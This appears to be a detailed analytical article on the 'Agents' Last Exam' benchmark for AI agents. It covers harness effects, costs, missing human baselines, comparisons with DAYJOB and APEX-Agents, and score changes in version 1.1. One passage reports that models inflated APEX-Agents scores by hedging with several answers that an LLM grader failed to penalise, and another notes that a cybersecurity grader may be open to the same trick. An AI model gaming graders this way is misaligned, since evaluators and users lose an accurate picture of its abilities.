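*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) compared models and harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from conflicting records. The tasks are based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. An agent passes a task only if it meets every requirement, including safety requirements such as not disclosing private information.

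The study began in November 2026 with 12 models and later expanded to 19. The researchers ran each model in five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and Pi), except for one pairing that they could not set up properly. Each pairing made three attempts at every task at each of three thinking budgets, for 900 attempts per pairing. The study therefore controls for the thinking budget and has much less random variation from run to run than the June ALE results.

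Across the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the results were:

| | Typical range across models | Typical range across harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 models | 47.9 points | 8.3 points |
| The five highest-scoring models | 7.9 points | 9.6 points |

The ranges in the table are medians. Across all 18 models, the model range was nearly six times the harness range, partly because there were 18 models and only five harnesses. If scores followed a bell curve, 18 results would span about 1.6 times as much as five, and adjusting for that would reduce the ratio to a little under four. Among the five best models, the harness range was slightly larger than the model range. Koc and colleagues caution that picking models by their scores narrows the model range, so this result isn't a general rule about strong models.

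The choice of harness affected some models much more than the averages show. Across the 18 models, harness averages differed by only 2.5 points, because a harness that suited one model could be a poor match for another. GPT-6 Astra passed a larger share of attempts than Claude Fable 5.2 in Pi (65.3% to 61.0%) but a smaller share in Claude Code (55.4% to 63.0%).

A harness can change the pass rate without changing the quality of the main decision. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152 times, mostly because they did not name the files behind their recommendation. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed for that reason alone, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. In ALE, a missing screenshot can reduce a score to zero, so a similar difference between harnesses could be mistaken for a difference in professional skill.

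*ShellBench* supports the team's view that the model matters more across a wide range of models, but it is not fully independent evidence. Xinyang Han, a core contributor to ALE, co-wrote it. Its lead author, Vincent Koc, is listed as an ALE data contributor and works for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness is one of the five tested. ShellBench's tasks are also personal errands that need no graphical desktop, and its models are newer than those in the June table. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, though in a check against human graders its grades matched theirs on 89.9% of individual requirements.

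### What did a passed task cost?

The harness affected resource use much more than it affected scores. With the same model, GPT-5.5, total cost ranged from $180 in Cursor to $570 in Codex. Running time ranged from 51 hours in ALE-Claw to 390 in Codex, and token use differed more than tenfold.

| Configuration | Pass rate | Mean score | Total API cost | Total hours | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
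| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 22.0% | 40.5 | $2,402 | 213 | 917 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 42.8 | $570 | 390 | 1,693 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 45.8 | $326 | 51 | 351 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 20.7% | 39.6 | $180 | 91 | 159 |
| Cursor, Composer 2.5 | 20.4% | 38.5 | $87 | 260 | 378 |

API cost is what a model's provider charges for tokens. It excludes the virtual machines and any time a person spends checking the work. The totals are a few percent too high because they double-count tasks that appear in two tiers. For example, the total for ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 is $326, but Snorkel AI gives $310.

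Dividing the total cost by the number of full passes gives the approximate cost of each passed task, including the money spent on failures:

- **Claude Code with Fable 5:** $2,402 / 33.4 = about $72
- **Codex with GPT-5.5:** $570 / 36.5 = about $16
- **Cursor with Composer 2.5:** $87 / 31 = about $2.80

Between 30% and 39% of each agent's bill went on the Last-Exam tier, where none of the three passed a task. On Near-Term, the easiest tier, Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 both passed 34.3% of tasks, but Fable 5 cost $953 and Composer 2.5 cost $23.

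The Composer figure is the least certain. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard lists the same pass rate and slightly fewer tokens, but a cost of $177, which suggests a different assumption about prices. At $177, each pass would cost about $5.70, still less than a tenth of the figure for Fable 5.

Token use alone is a poor guide to cost. Codex used almost five times as many tokens as ALE-Claw with the same model but cost less than twice as much, probably because of caching. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and an agent resends much of the same text at every step, so a harness that uses caching well can process many more tokens for the same money.

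### Did more spending bring higher scores?

Across 15 of the 16 main configurations, the correlation between total cost and pass rate was about 0.1. Running time and token use didn't reliably predict better results either. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 averaged 45.8 in about 51 hours, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 took 466 hours and averaged 37.2. With Opus 4.7, ALE-Claw used about 1,373 million tokens and averaged 40.5, while Cursor used about 460 million and averaged 41.8.

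High token use can be a sign that a task is difficult. Codex with GPT-5.5 used about 20 million tokens per task on the Last-Exam tier, compared with 8 million on Near-Term. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying can use a lot of tokens without making progress.

These comparisons also mix models with different abilities and prices, so they don't show whether a particular agent would do better with a larger budget. *ShellBench* has better evidence on that question. Of its 19 models, 18 passed more tasks at their highest thinking budget than at their lowest. The median gain was 9.9 points, more than the typical range across harnesses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, while Claude Fable 5.2 rose only from 60.6% to 63.5%. Gemini 4 Carbon fell by 4.1 points.

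One ALE result supports this. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of tasks in June, but Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard later listed the same pairing at 27.0%. The later entry used more than three times as many tokens and cost about twice as much. A larger thinking budget, a newer version of the harness or a fix for a fault in the first run could explain the improvement. The 11-point change is larger than either of the harness ranges that the team used to estimate the three-to-one ratio.

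## Do the scores show whether agents can do these jobs?

The June scores are good evidence that nobody could yet rely on agents to finish specialist computer work unsupervised. They are much weaker evidence of how far agents were from human professionals, because "Agents' Last Exam" reports no human score. The same models have very different pass rates on other tests of paid work, and sometimes rank in a different order.

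### What the team concludes from the scores

Sun and colleagues argue that an agent that passes the exam in a profession is ready for sustained work in it, because the tasks come from real projects, cover all 55 subfields and have objective grading. In the talk that Snorkel AI published, the speakers applied the same reasoning to low scores, saying that agents were "nowhere near reliable" on the work ALE covers. They said that once agents are reliable, the exam will help confirm that companies can deploy them.

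It takes less evidence to show that an agent can't do a job than to show that it can. An agent that fails three-quarters of its tasks can't do such work unchecked, though it may still be useful. To conclude from a high score that an agent can do a job, we would also need to know that the tasks are representative of the rest of the job.

The June scores don't test the team's broader claim that a lack of good tests largely explains why AI had changed so few industries. Companies may also have been slow to adopt agents because of the cost of checking the agents' work, or because they were unsure who would be responsible for mistakes.

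### Do the public tasks represent the rest of the exam?

The June table covers only the public tasks. Sun and colleagues consider these representative of the full pool because the pass rates of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on the two sets correlated at 0.89 across industry clusters.

The correlation supports the ranking of fields more than the level of the scores, because it would stay the same if every cluster's rate on the full pool were ten points higher. Most clusters did have a higher rate on the full pool. With 13 clusters, the 95% range for the correlation is also wide, from about 0.67 to 0.97.

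Agents could score substantially higher on the full set of tasks than on the public set. All 38 tasks in the Last-Exam tier are public, so they make up 25% of the public set but only about 3% of the roughly 1,170 tasks that had passed every check. The team does not give pass rates for the full set, but Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the public tasks outside Last-Exam. If it passed private tasks at the same rate, it would score roughly 31% on the full set, compared with 24% on the public set.

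A pass rate of 24% doesn't mean that agents could do 24% of professional work, because even the full pool of tasks isn't a representative sample of that work. The pool contains projects that experts offered or the team commissioned, and only those whose results could be checked reliably. The team did not weight fields by employment or earnings. In ALE v1.1, for example, computing and mathematics supply 16% of the tasks, although the speakers said these fields make up about 7% of the US job market.

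### How would human experts score?

Sun and colleagues don't report having a person take the exam with the same instructions, graders and five-hour limit as the agents. Every task has an expert's answer, so at least one person could do the work. But that expert was working on their own project, usually over days or weeks, and the team built the grader around the result. Another expert who started from the written description might use a different method, miss an unstated convention or forget a required screenshot. Engineers do a trial run of each task, but the team doesn't publish any scores from those runs.

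The 24.0% figure is hard to interpret without a human score. If other experts would pass 90% of the tasks, agents were far behind. But if experts would pass only half, because some descriptions are ambiguous or some tolerances too narrow, the gap would be much smaller and flaws in the exam would explain some of the agents' failures.

The size of the gap would also depend on the time allowed. Few people could finish a project in five hours if it originally took them two weeks, so agents might beat experts on some tasks under the exam's time limit. Experts given as long as they needed would probably have done far better than the agents of mid-2026. An employer would want to know both results, because agents can be worth using for their speed even when their best work is worse than an expert's.

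A fairly small study of practitioners would help a lot. If they attempted 30 randomly chosen public tasks from their own fields and passed 80% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points, narrow enough to show a clear gap between them and the best agent.

GDPval avoids this problem because its graders compare each AI result with a professional's work on the same task. Like ALE, *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of healthcare and finance work, doesn't report how often professionals pass its tasks, though it estimates that they would take a professional about 14 to 17 hours on average.

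### How much do near misses matter?

ALE's pass rate counts nearly correct work as a failure, and DAYJOB shows how much such a rule can lower a score. DAYJOB's graders check each attempt against a list of yes/no criteria, typically about 50 per task, and the attempt passes only if it meets all of them. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts, but it missed at most one criterion in 37.8% of them and met at least 90% of the criteria in 62.4%.

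But the part an agent misses can be the one that matters most. In one DAYJOB task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out. Someone has entered a share price in South African cents as if it were in rand, which overstates a holding by about $25.7 million. An agent could find this error and still advise sending the reports as soon as someone confirms how the price was quoted, before anyone corrects the figure. That answer can meet 19 of the task's 20 criteria, which would be enough to pass if the threshold were 95%.

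The ALE team already charts each agent's score on every task, so it could publish similar figures. Pass rates at score thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 would show how many failures were near misses, although experts would still have to judge whether the missing parts made the work unusable.

### Does passing the tasks mean an agent can do the job?

Even an agent that fully passes a task has done only part of a job. In Sun and colleagues' description of manufacturing, process planners choose the machines, programmers write the tool paths, industrial engineers balance the production line, and quality engineers plan the inspections. When a part drifts out of specification, someone has to work out which earlier step caused it and send the work back. An ALE task covers one or a few of these steps and ends when the agent delivers its files.

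ALE tasks also specify what the agent should produce and supply the input files and software. Requests at work are often vaguer. DAYJOB's healthcare requests average 49 words and come with about 20 files, some of them irrelevant. A request can also be based on a mistake. In one task, a clinician asks for a quick look at the lab results before sending a patient home with "textbook Bell's Palsy". The chart contains signs of a possible torn artery in the neck, so a good answer has to challenge the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that the symptoms could have such a cause but still judged it reasonable to discharge the patient.

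An agent that can't do a job alone can still save an expert time. Suppose the expert checks every result and redoes every failed task from scratch. If *p* is the agent's pass rate and *c* is the time needed to check a result, as a fraction of the time needed to do the task, the expert's time per task is:

**c + (1 − p)**

Suppose an expert checks everything an agent produces and redoes the failed tasks from scratch. The agent saves time only if *c*, the time needed to check a task as a fraction of the time needed to do it, is smaller than *p*, the agent's pass rate. At the best pass rate in June, checking had to take less than 24% as long as doing the work. The same agent passed 38.1% of Near-Term tasks, so the limit there was 38%. The limits would be higher if the expert could build on unfinished work. An agent that fails most of its tasks may therefore be worth using for tool paths, which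 a simulation can check quickly, but not for work that an expert has to go through line by line.

How much checking an agent needs also depends on whether people can tell which of its results are likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level. The researchers then looked for the cheapest policy for referring verdicts to a clinician that would make the combined system 76% reliable. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach that target clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

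ALE gives agents no credit for flagging doubtful work, so two agents with the same pass rate could need very different amounts of supervision. In the mould-flow task, for instance, Claude Code reported estimates alongside real simulation results, and an engineer would have needed to know which figures were estimates.

### Has anyone found errors in the tasks or graders?

I found no published outside audit of ALE's tasks or graders, and the team does not appear to have answered any named critic in print. The closest equivalent is the question session after the June talk, where one person asked for quantitative evidence that ALE's rankings agree with those of other benchmarks, including for models in the middle of the table. The speakers gave no correlation or other figure, but replied that GPT-5.5 and Claude Code were at the top, as people would expect, and that models such as Kimi and DeepSeek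 were in the second tier.

Another questioner asked whether developers could raise their scores by training a model on the tasks. The speakers said people would do this, but the advantage would disappear when the team replaced the public tasks. Replacing tasks is a reasonable defence against memorizing particular ones, but it is less effective against training on the exam's general style, such as its folder layout and typical file checks, which stay the same when the tasks change.

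Outsiders can inspect the scoring code that the ALE team has released, but access to the reference answers requires manual approval, according to the team's data page. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, and also for independent experts to find a wrong answer or an unfair tolerance.

In the benchmark's code, most graders first check that every reference file is in place and give a score of zero if one is missing. Sun and colleagues present this as protection against inflated scores, but it also means a setup fault can look like a failure by the agent. The team's charts could help find such faults by showing tasks on which every agent scored zero. Such a task may be very hard or broken, and running the expert's answer through the grader could help show which.

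Snorkel AI's pages show that the public set later shrank. The June table has 152 tasks, the archive lists 147, and v1.1 has 122. Snorkel AI gives no reason for the cut, so the cut is not evidence that the missing tasks had errors.

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the AI training-data company Mercor, shows how a grading flaw can affect published results. It tests work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report that in early July they found models raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. The grader, a language model, checked whether the right answer was among them and did not penalize the wrong ones.

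Mercor had experts audit the tasks three times, reduced the number of tasks from 480 to 240, and told the models not to hedge. Its new judge model gives no credit for hedged items. Even with the warning, this rule lowered some older models' scores on the main measure by more than 20%, and the ranking changed below first place. The judge's false-negative rate also rose from 5.3% to 8.0%, which presumably means that the new judge rejects more correct answers.

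ALE's graders are less vulnerable to this trick because most of them expect one value in a fixed field or one file in a fixed format. A possible exception is the cybersecurity task *snake_crackme*, whose grader compares "every candidate" in the agent's file with a secret answer. Hedging could help there if an agent can list several candidates, although a long secret would still be very hard to guess.

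### How do other tests of paid work compare?

The five tests below all use realistic professional work, but they differ in who grades it and what counts as success.

| Test | Work covered | Who grades | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 55 subfields | Mostly code | Full credit from the task's grader |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | Human experts, who don't know which result is the AI's | A result at least as good as a professional's |
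| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | Human experts | Work that a client would accept |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Banking, consulting and corporate law | A DeepSeek model | Every criterion met |
| DAYJOB | Healthcare and finance | Claude Opus 4.8 | Every criterion met |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are closest to an employer's own judgment, because people decide whether the work is good enough. But neither helps to rank the agents in the June table. Finley and colleagues cite a score of 2.5% for the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, but that figure comes from a 2025 paper and predates the models in the table. GDPval's comparisons show which results are preferred, which is not equivalent to a pass rate. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports GDPval results on its leaderboard as Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons.

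A different model leads each of the other three tests in the latest published results. Claude Fable 5.1 led APEX-Agents 1.1 in early September with 68.6%. Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 led DAYJOB with 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. Gemini 4 Carbon leads ALE v1.1 with 45.9%. The leaders differ partly because the tests did not all include the same models.

Claude Fable 5's scores varied widely between tests, and none of them measures the share of professional work it could do. It passed 22.0% of ALE's public tasks in June. In the same month it scored 45.0% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). On DAYJOB it passed 5.6% of healthcare attempts and 9.0% of finance attempts.

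The number of criteria alone could produce differences of this size. APEX-Agents 1.1 has about four criteria per task, while DAYJOB has about 50. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. Its chances of passing a task would then be:

- **With 4 criteria:** 0.95^4 = 81%
- **With 50 criteria:** 0.95^50 = 8%

The actual effect is smaller because real criteria are not independent, and one wrong number can cause several failures. But an agent with the same error rate on two tests can still look nearly ready on one and nearly useless on the other.

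### Do the tests rank the same models in the same order?

On ALE, Codex with GPT-5.5 finished slightly ahead of Claude Code with Fable 5. But on APEX-Agents in June, Fable 5 scored 45.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.4%, with margins of error of 4.1 and 3.9 points. Claude Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 there, with 42.5%, although it was well behind on ALE.

The ranges for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 overlap, but that does not make the result a tie. If Mercor's figures are 95% margins, as their size suggests, the margin on the difference is:

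**√(4.1² + 3.9²) = 5.7 points**

Fable 5 led on APEX-Agents by 6.6 points, just enough to distinguish its lead from chance. GPT-5.5 led on ALE by about 2 points, with a margin of error of 9.5 points, so its lead is less well supported than Fable 5's.

Mercor also ran all the models in the same simple type of harness, while ALE tested Fable 5 only in Claude Code. However, Mercor published these scores about a month before it discovered the hedging problem. It has not said how much hedging affected these two models, so the 6.6-point gap may partly reflect how the models presented their answers.

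The choice of fields could also explain the reversal. In consulting, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by only 2.3 points, 46.4% to 44.1%. If the three fields count equally, Fable 5's average lead in banking and law must have been almost 9 points. ALE has few legal tasks and many in engineering and science, so strengths in law and banking count for much less on ALE.

DAYJOB tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5. That model had scored 30.6% on ALE's public tasks in July, ahead of Fable 5's 22.0%. On DAYJOB it scored 1.6% in healthcare and 5.5% in finance, both behind Fable 5. It trailed by only about two healthcare tasks and three finance tasks, so this reversal is weak evidence that Fable 5 is better at such work.

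Six models appear on both DAYJOB and the current ALE leaderboard from Snorkel AI. The table leaves out GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran with reasoning off on ALE but at the maximum setting on DAYJOB.

| Model | ALE v1.1 | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 11.6% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
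| GLM 5.3 | 26.2% | 0.4% | 6.0% |

Opus 5.5 ranked first and GPT-6 Astra second on both tests, but their leads over the other models differed. Kimi K3 passed about four-fifths as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra on ALE, but between a tenth and a fifth as many on DAYJOB. Its ALE score alone could badly mislead someone choosing a cheaper model for finance work. The harnesses may explain some of the difference, since Kimi K3 ran in its maker's own harness on ALE, while DAYJOB used one harness for every model.

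The ranking can also change within one test if the measure changes. On APEX-Agents 1.1, Fable 5.1 had the highest average pass rate, but GPT-6 Astra passed the most tasks on all four attempts (56.3%). ALE's June table includes no measure of consistency, which an employer would want before relying on an agent.

### Do these tests measure one ability or several?

If tests of paid work measured a separate professional ability, models' scores on those tests should correlate even after accounting for their scores on academic tests. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for such an ability in results that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July, covering 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Zhu classed four of the benchmarks as economic: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of customer-service work. The analysis did not include ALE, and Zhu dropped APEX-Agents because too few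 models had scores on it.

Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with a score on every benchmark. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the economic benchmarks still did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had set in advance.

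Zhu got a different answer from a second test, hiding each economic benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones. A version with three factors explained 81%, a small improvement but more than chance would readily produce. The three-factor version did better than the average with linear prediction methods, which fitted the data best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also helped to predict the eight non-economic benchmarks, so they are not evidence of a special ability for paid work.

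The same is probably true of ALE to some extent, because newer and generally stronger models tend to do better on it too. Its scores would then help show broad differences between models but be less useful for choosing between two released within a few months of each other, such as GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. A buyer choosing between those two would learn more from a test that closely resembles the buyer's own work.

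Zhu's study compares benchmarks only with one another, so it can't show whether any of them predicts workplace performance. Researchers could test this for ALE by giving several agents real assignments in one field and recording how often practitioners accept the work without changes. If agents with higher ALE scores in that field also had more of their work accepted, employers would have a much better reason to use the exam when deciding what to delegate.

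## Can the June scores be compared with the higher scores reported since?

The June scores are only roughly comparable with later ones, because many later reports use a different measure and the exam has changed. The best published pass rate rose from 24.0% in June to 47.5% by about the end of November 2026. Better agents probably account for about two-thirds of that rise.

In late November, these five configurations led Snorkel AI's leaderboard for ALE v1.1, the 122-task version of the exam:

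| Model | Harness | Pass rate (%) | Mean score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ALE-Claw | 45.9 | 77.4 |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | Kimi Code | 43.4 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 43.4 | 71.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Codex | 41.8 | 69.8 |

Snorkel AI's site lists a newer top three of GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% and Qwen 4 at 46.7%. The last two figures carry symbols that the site does not explain. Fable 5.2's score doesn't match a whole number of passes out of 122 tasks, so it may be an average of several runs or exclude some tasks.

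GPT-6.2 Astra's score is equivalent to 58 passes, two more than Gemini 4 Carbon had. The margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the ranking of the top models is no more certain than it was in June.

### Why are some reported scores above 50?

The highest figures in company announcements are mean scores, which include partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), a launch announcement from 9 July, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 53.6 and says that it beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points. That implies a score of 40.5 for Fable 5, which matches its mean score in June, not its pass rate of 22.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate was 30.6%, so comparing its score of 53.6 with June's best pass rate of 24.0% would wrongly suggest that agents' success rate had more than doubled in a month.

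A table in the same announcement gives GPT-5.6 Sol 52.7% instead of 53.6, without explaining the difference. The percent sign makes the figure easy to mistake for a pass rate. OpenAI's later launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, also uses a percent sign, listing GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%. That figure is the model's mean score on the earlier task set, where it passed 34.2% of tasks.

Other developers have used both measures. LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists these figures from company announcements:

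| Developer and date | Model | Figure | Measure | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, October | Gemini 4 Argon | 39.5 | Pass rate | Not stated |
| Moonshot AI, October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 43.2 | Pass rate | v1.1 |
| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Terra | 60.0 | Probably mean score | Earlier |
| Google, November | A Google model | 75.8 | Mean score | v1.1 |

The website ranks all of these in one column. It also reports a "snapshot trend" of +32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November, which is Google's mean score minus Moonshot's pass rate.

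A second problem with OpenAI's 13.1-point lead over Fable 5 is that Fable 5's score later changed. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the earlier task set lists Fable 5 with a mean score of 48.7, and OpenAI used that figure in its GPT-6 Astra announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol's score stayed at 53.6, so its lead shrank to 4.9 points. The smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which OpenAI had also said outperformed Fable 5, now led it by only about 1 to 2 points.

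The most likely reason for the change is that the June run used a weaker version of Fable 5. Huang (2026) wrote in a 12 June post introducing the exam that the researchers had confirmed a "downgrade" of the model. The post does not describe the downgrade, but a downgrade would be consistent with Snorkel AI's warning that Anthropic may have served a less capable variant during testing.

### What changed in ALE v1.1?

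The ALE team appears to have switched versions in the second half of October. According to LLM Reference, the official leaderboard still showed results from the earlier set on 19 October, and Moonshot had reported a v1.1 score by 23 October.

The number of scored tasks probably fell from 152 to 122. Snorkel AI says the earlier set had 147 tasks, but the pass rates on its archived leaderboard fit the 152 tasks in the June table. For example, Opus 5.5's 38.2% matches 58 passes out of 152, while no whole number of passes out of 147 rounds to 38.2%.

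Neither the ALE team nor Snorkel AI seems to have published release notes listing the removed or repaired tasks. Examples on Snorkel AI's earlier page included a mould-flow simulation, a task on annotating clinical gene variants and one on rebuilding Apple's 2024 financial statement. The v1.1 page has different examples in place of all three. Those tasks may have been removed from the exam, or they may still be in it and just no longer be used as examples.

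It isn't clear that the team dropped the whole Last-Exam tier. The other two tiers have 67 and 55 tasks, which add up to 122, but some tasks belong to both, so there are only 114 distinct tasks between them. The v1.1 examples also still include extracting figures from a 10-K report, which was a Last-Exam task in June.

The team probably corrected one Near-Term task or its scoring code before v1.1. Nine June configurations, from four models and six harnesses, each have exactly one more pass on the archived leaderboard than in the June scores, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. For Cursor with Claude Opus 4.7 and for Grok CLI, the extra pass is in the Near-Term tier. The extra pass raised each configuration's pass rate by only 0.7 points.

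### How much did the new task set raise scores?

No configuration from the June table has a published v1.1 score, so the effect has to be estimated from newer agents. Six configurations with some reasoning enabled, or with no reasoning setting listed, have scores on both sets. The number of passes is in brackets.

| Configuration | Thinking budget | Earlier set | v1.1 | Change in pass rate | Change in mean score |
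|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | Max on both | 38.2% (58) | 43.4% (53) | +5.2 | +8.4 |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | Max on both | 28.3% (43) | 35.2% (43) | +6.9 | +11.4 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Not listed on either | 34.2% (52) | 42.6% (52) | +8.4 | +13.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not listed, then Max | 30.6% (46.5) | 30.3% (37) | −0.3 | −5.2 |
| Claude Code, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | High, then Max | 29.6% (45) | 29.5% (36) | −0.1 | +2.9 |
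| Codex, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | High, then Max | 27.0% (41) | 29.5% (36) | +2.5 | +6.0 |

The table omits GPT-5.6 Luna, whose pass rate fell from 30.3% to 5.7%, because its v1.1 run had reasoning turned off.

Only Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 have the same harness and listed thinking budget on both sets. Their pass rates rose by 5.2 and 6.9 points, so about 6 points is a reasonable estimate of the effect. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose more, and that comparison may also be fair, but the leaderboard doesn't list its thinking budget.

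GPT-6 Astra passed the same number of tasks on both sets, as did Kimi K3. Removing 30 tasks that an agent failed, and changing nothing else, would multiply the agent's pass rate by 152/122, or about 1.25. That would raise GPT-6 Astra from 34.2% to 42.6% and Kimi K3 from 28.3% to 35.2%, which are exactly their v1.1 scores.

The MiniMax results don't fit this explanation. In Claude Code, MiniMax M3.1 Flash had nine fewer passes on v1.1, even with a larger thinking budget. If removed tasks were the only cause, MiniMax would have passed at least nine of them while the generally stronger GPT-6 Astra passed none. New runs and other changes to the exam probably also affected the scores. Kimi K3 generated 7.5 million output tokens on each set even though v1.1 has fewer tasks, which suggests that the v1.1 figure comes from a new run.

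What the 6 points mean depends on why the tasks were removed. If they were broken, the June scores were too low, because agents got zeros for work that nobody could have completed. In the extreme case, if Codex with GPT-5.5 failed all 30 of them, its June score on the remaining tasks would have been 29.9% instead of 24.0%. If the tasks were sound but very hard, v1.1 is just an easier exam. A list of the removed tasks with a reason for each would settle this.

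### How much of the rise reflects better agents?

The archived leaderboard makes it possible to split the rise from 24.0% to 47.5% into four steps.

| Step | Pass rate | Change | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, June result to later result | 24.0% to 26.6% | 2.6 | New run of the same model |
| GPT-5.5 to Opus 5.5, earlier set | 26.6% to 38.2% | 11.6 | Better agent |
| Opus 5.5, earlier set to v1.1 | 38.2% to 43.4% | 5.2 | Different tasks |
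| Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, v1.1 | 43.4% to 47.5% | 4.1 | Better agent |

The two steps with a newer agent add up to 15.7 of the 23.5 points, or 67%. If the comparison goes through GPT-6 Astra instead of Opus 5.5, they add up to 12.5 points, or 53%, because Astra gained more from the change of tasks. The share would be 78% if GPT-5.5's own score improved only because of a better version of Codex.

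The two runs in that first step differed substantially. In June, Codex with GPT-5.5 took 390 hours and used about 1.7 billion tokens, while the archived entry took 97 hours and used about 570 million. The leaderboard doesn't show whether OpenAI had updated Codex, the testers had changed the thinking budget, or both.

The second step, a gain of 11.6 points, is the best evidence of progress. Both of its results use the earlier task set, and the gain is slightly larger than the 10.4-point margin of error calculated by treating them as independent. The final 4.1-point gain could easily be due to chance. "Better agents" also includes agents that spend more, since Opus 5.5 ran at its maximum thinking budget and cost $1,340, compared with about $600 for the later GPT-5.5 run.

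However, higher spending can't explain the results of GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. It passed 25.0% of tasks on the earlier set, with a mean score of 50.9, for $21. The June leader passed 24.0% for $570. Luna therefore cost about 55 cents per passed task, compared with about $16 for the June leader.

Pass rates also understate the improvement, because newer agents score higher on the tasks they fail. On the earlier set, Opus 5.5 averaged about 40 points on the tasks it failed, compared with about 25 for Codex with GPT-5.5 in June.

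One chart on the v1.1 page could mislead readers because its figures are probably left over from the earlier version. It shows the best result for each harness as 15.8% for Claude Code and 25% for Codex, which is close to the June results, but the leaderboard above it has both over 40%.

### Did agents improve on the hardest tasks?

Agents have improved on the Last-Exam tier, but the published results for that tier come from the earlier task set. Snorkel AI's v1.1 page has no scores by tier. The table shows each tier's pass rate, then its mean score, on the earlier set.

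| Tier | Codex, GPT-5.5 (June) | Codex, GPT-5.5 (later) | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 38.1% / 64.7 | 44.0% / 72.4 | 53.7% / 83.9 |
| Full-Spectrum | 22.7% / 36.0 | 22.4% / 37.6 | 32.7% / 58.4 |
| Last-Exam | 0.0% / 11.2 | 2.6% / 14.2 | 15.8% / 33.9 |

Opus 5.5 has the best result on the archived leaderboard, passing six of the 38 Last-Exam tasks (15.8%). GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed five each. With so few tasks, six passes are compatible with an underlying rate between 6% and 31%. But the improvement does not depend on one lucky run, since nine configurations passed at least four tasks and none of the 16 main configurations in June had passed more than one.

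Scores on this tier would probably rise a little even without better agents, because the team selected tasks that agents had done badly on. GPT-5.5 gained one pass and 3 points on its mean score in a later run, which gives some idea of the size of this effect. That gain is far smaller than the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5. Fable 5 went from no passes to three, but that comparison is less useful because Anthropic may have served different variants of the model.

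### Could developers have trained on the tasks?

Developers have had time to train on the public tasks since June, but I am not aware of evidence that any did. Speakers in the Snorkel AI talk described a familiar cycle in which AI companies follow a new benchmark, assemble training data to improve on it and announce record scores. Sun said this would not be a problem if the benchmark reflected real work, since a high score would then mean agents could do that work.

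That argument applies to training on the skills the exam tests, such as using simulation software or reading financial filings, but not to training on the public tasks themselves. The two can be hard to separate. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which should help on ALE even if the training included none of its tasks. A company could also use the run records it gets from the ALE team to find a general weakness or to write practice tasks that closely resemble the public ones.

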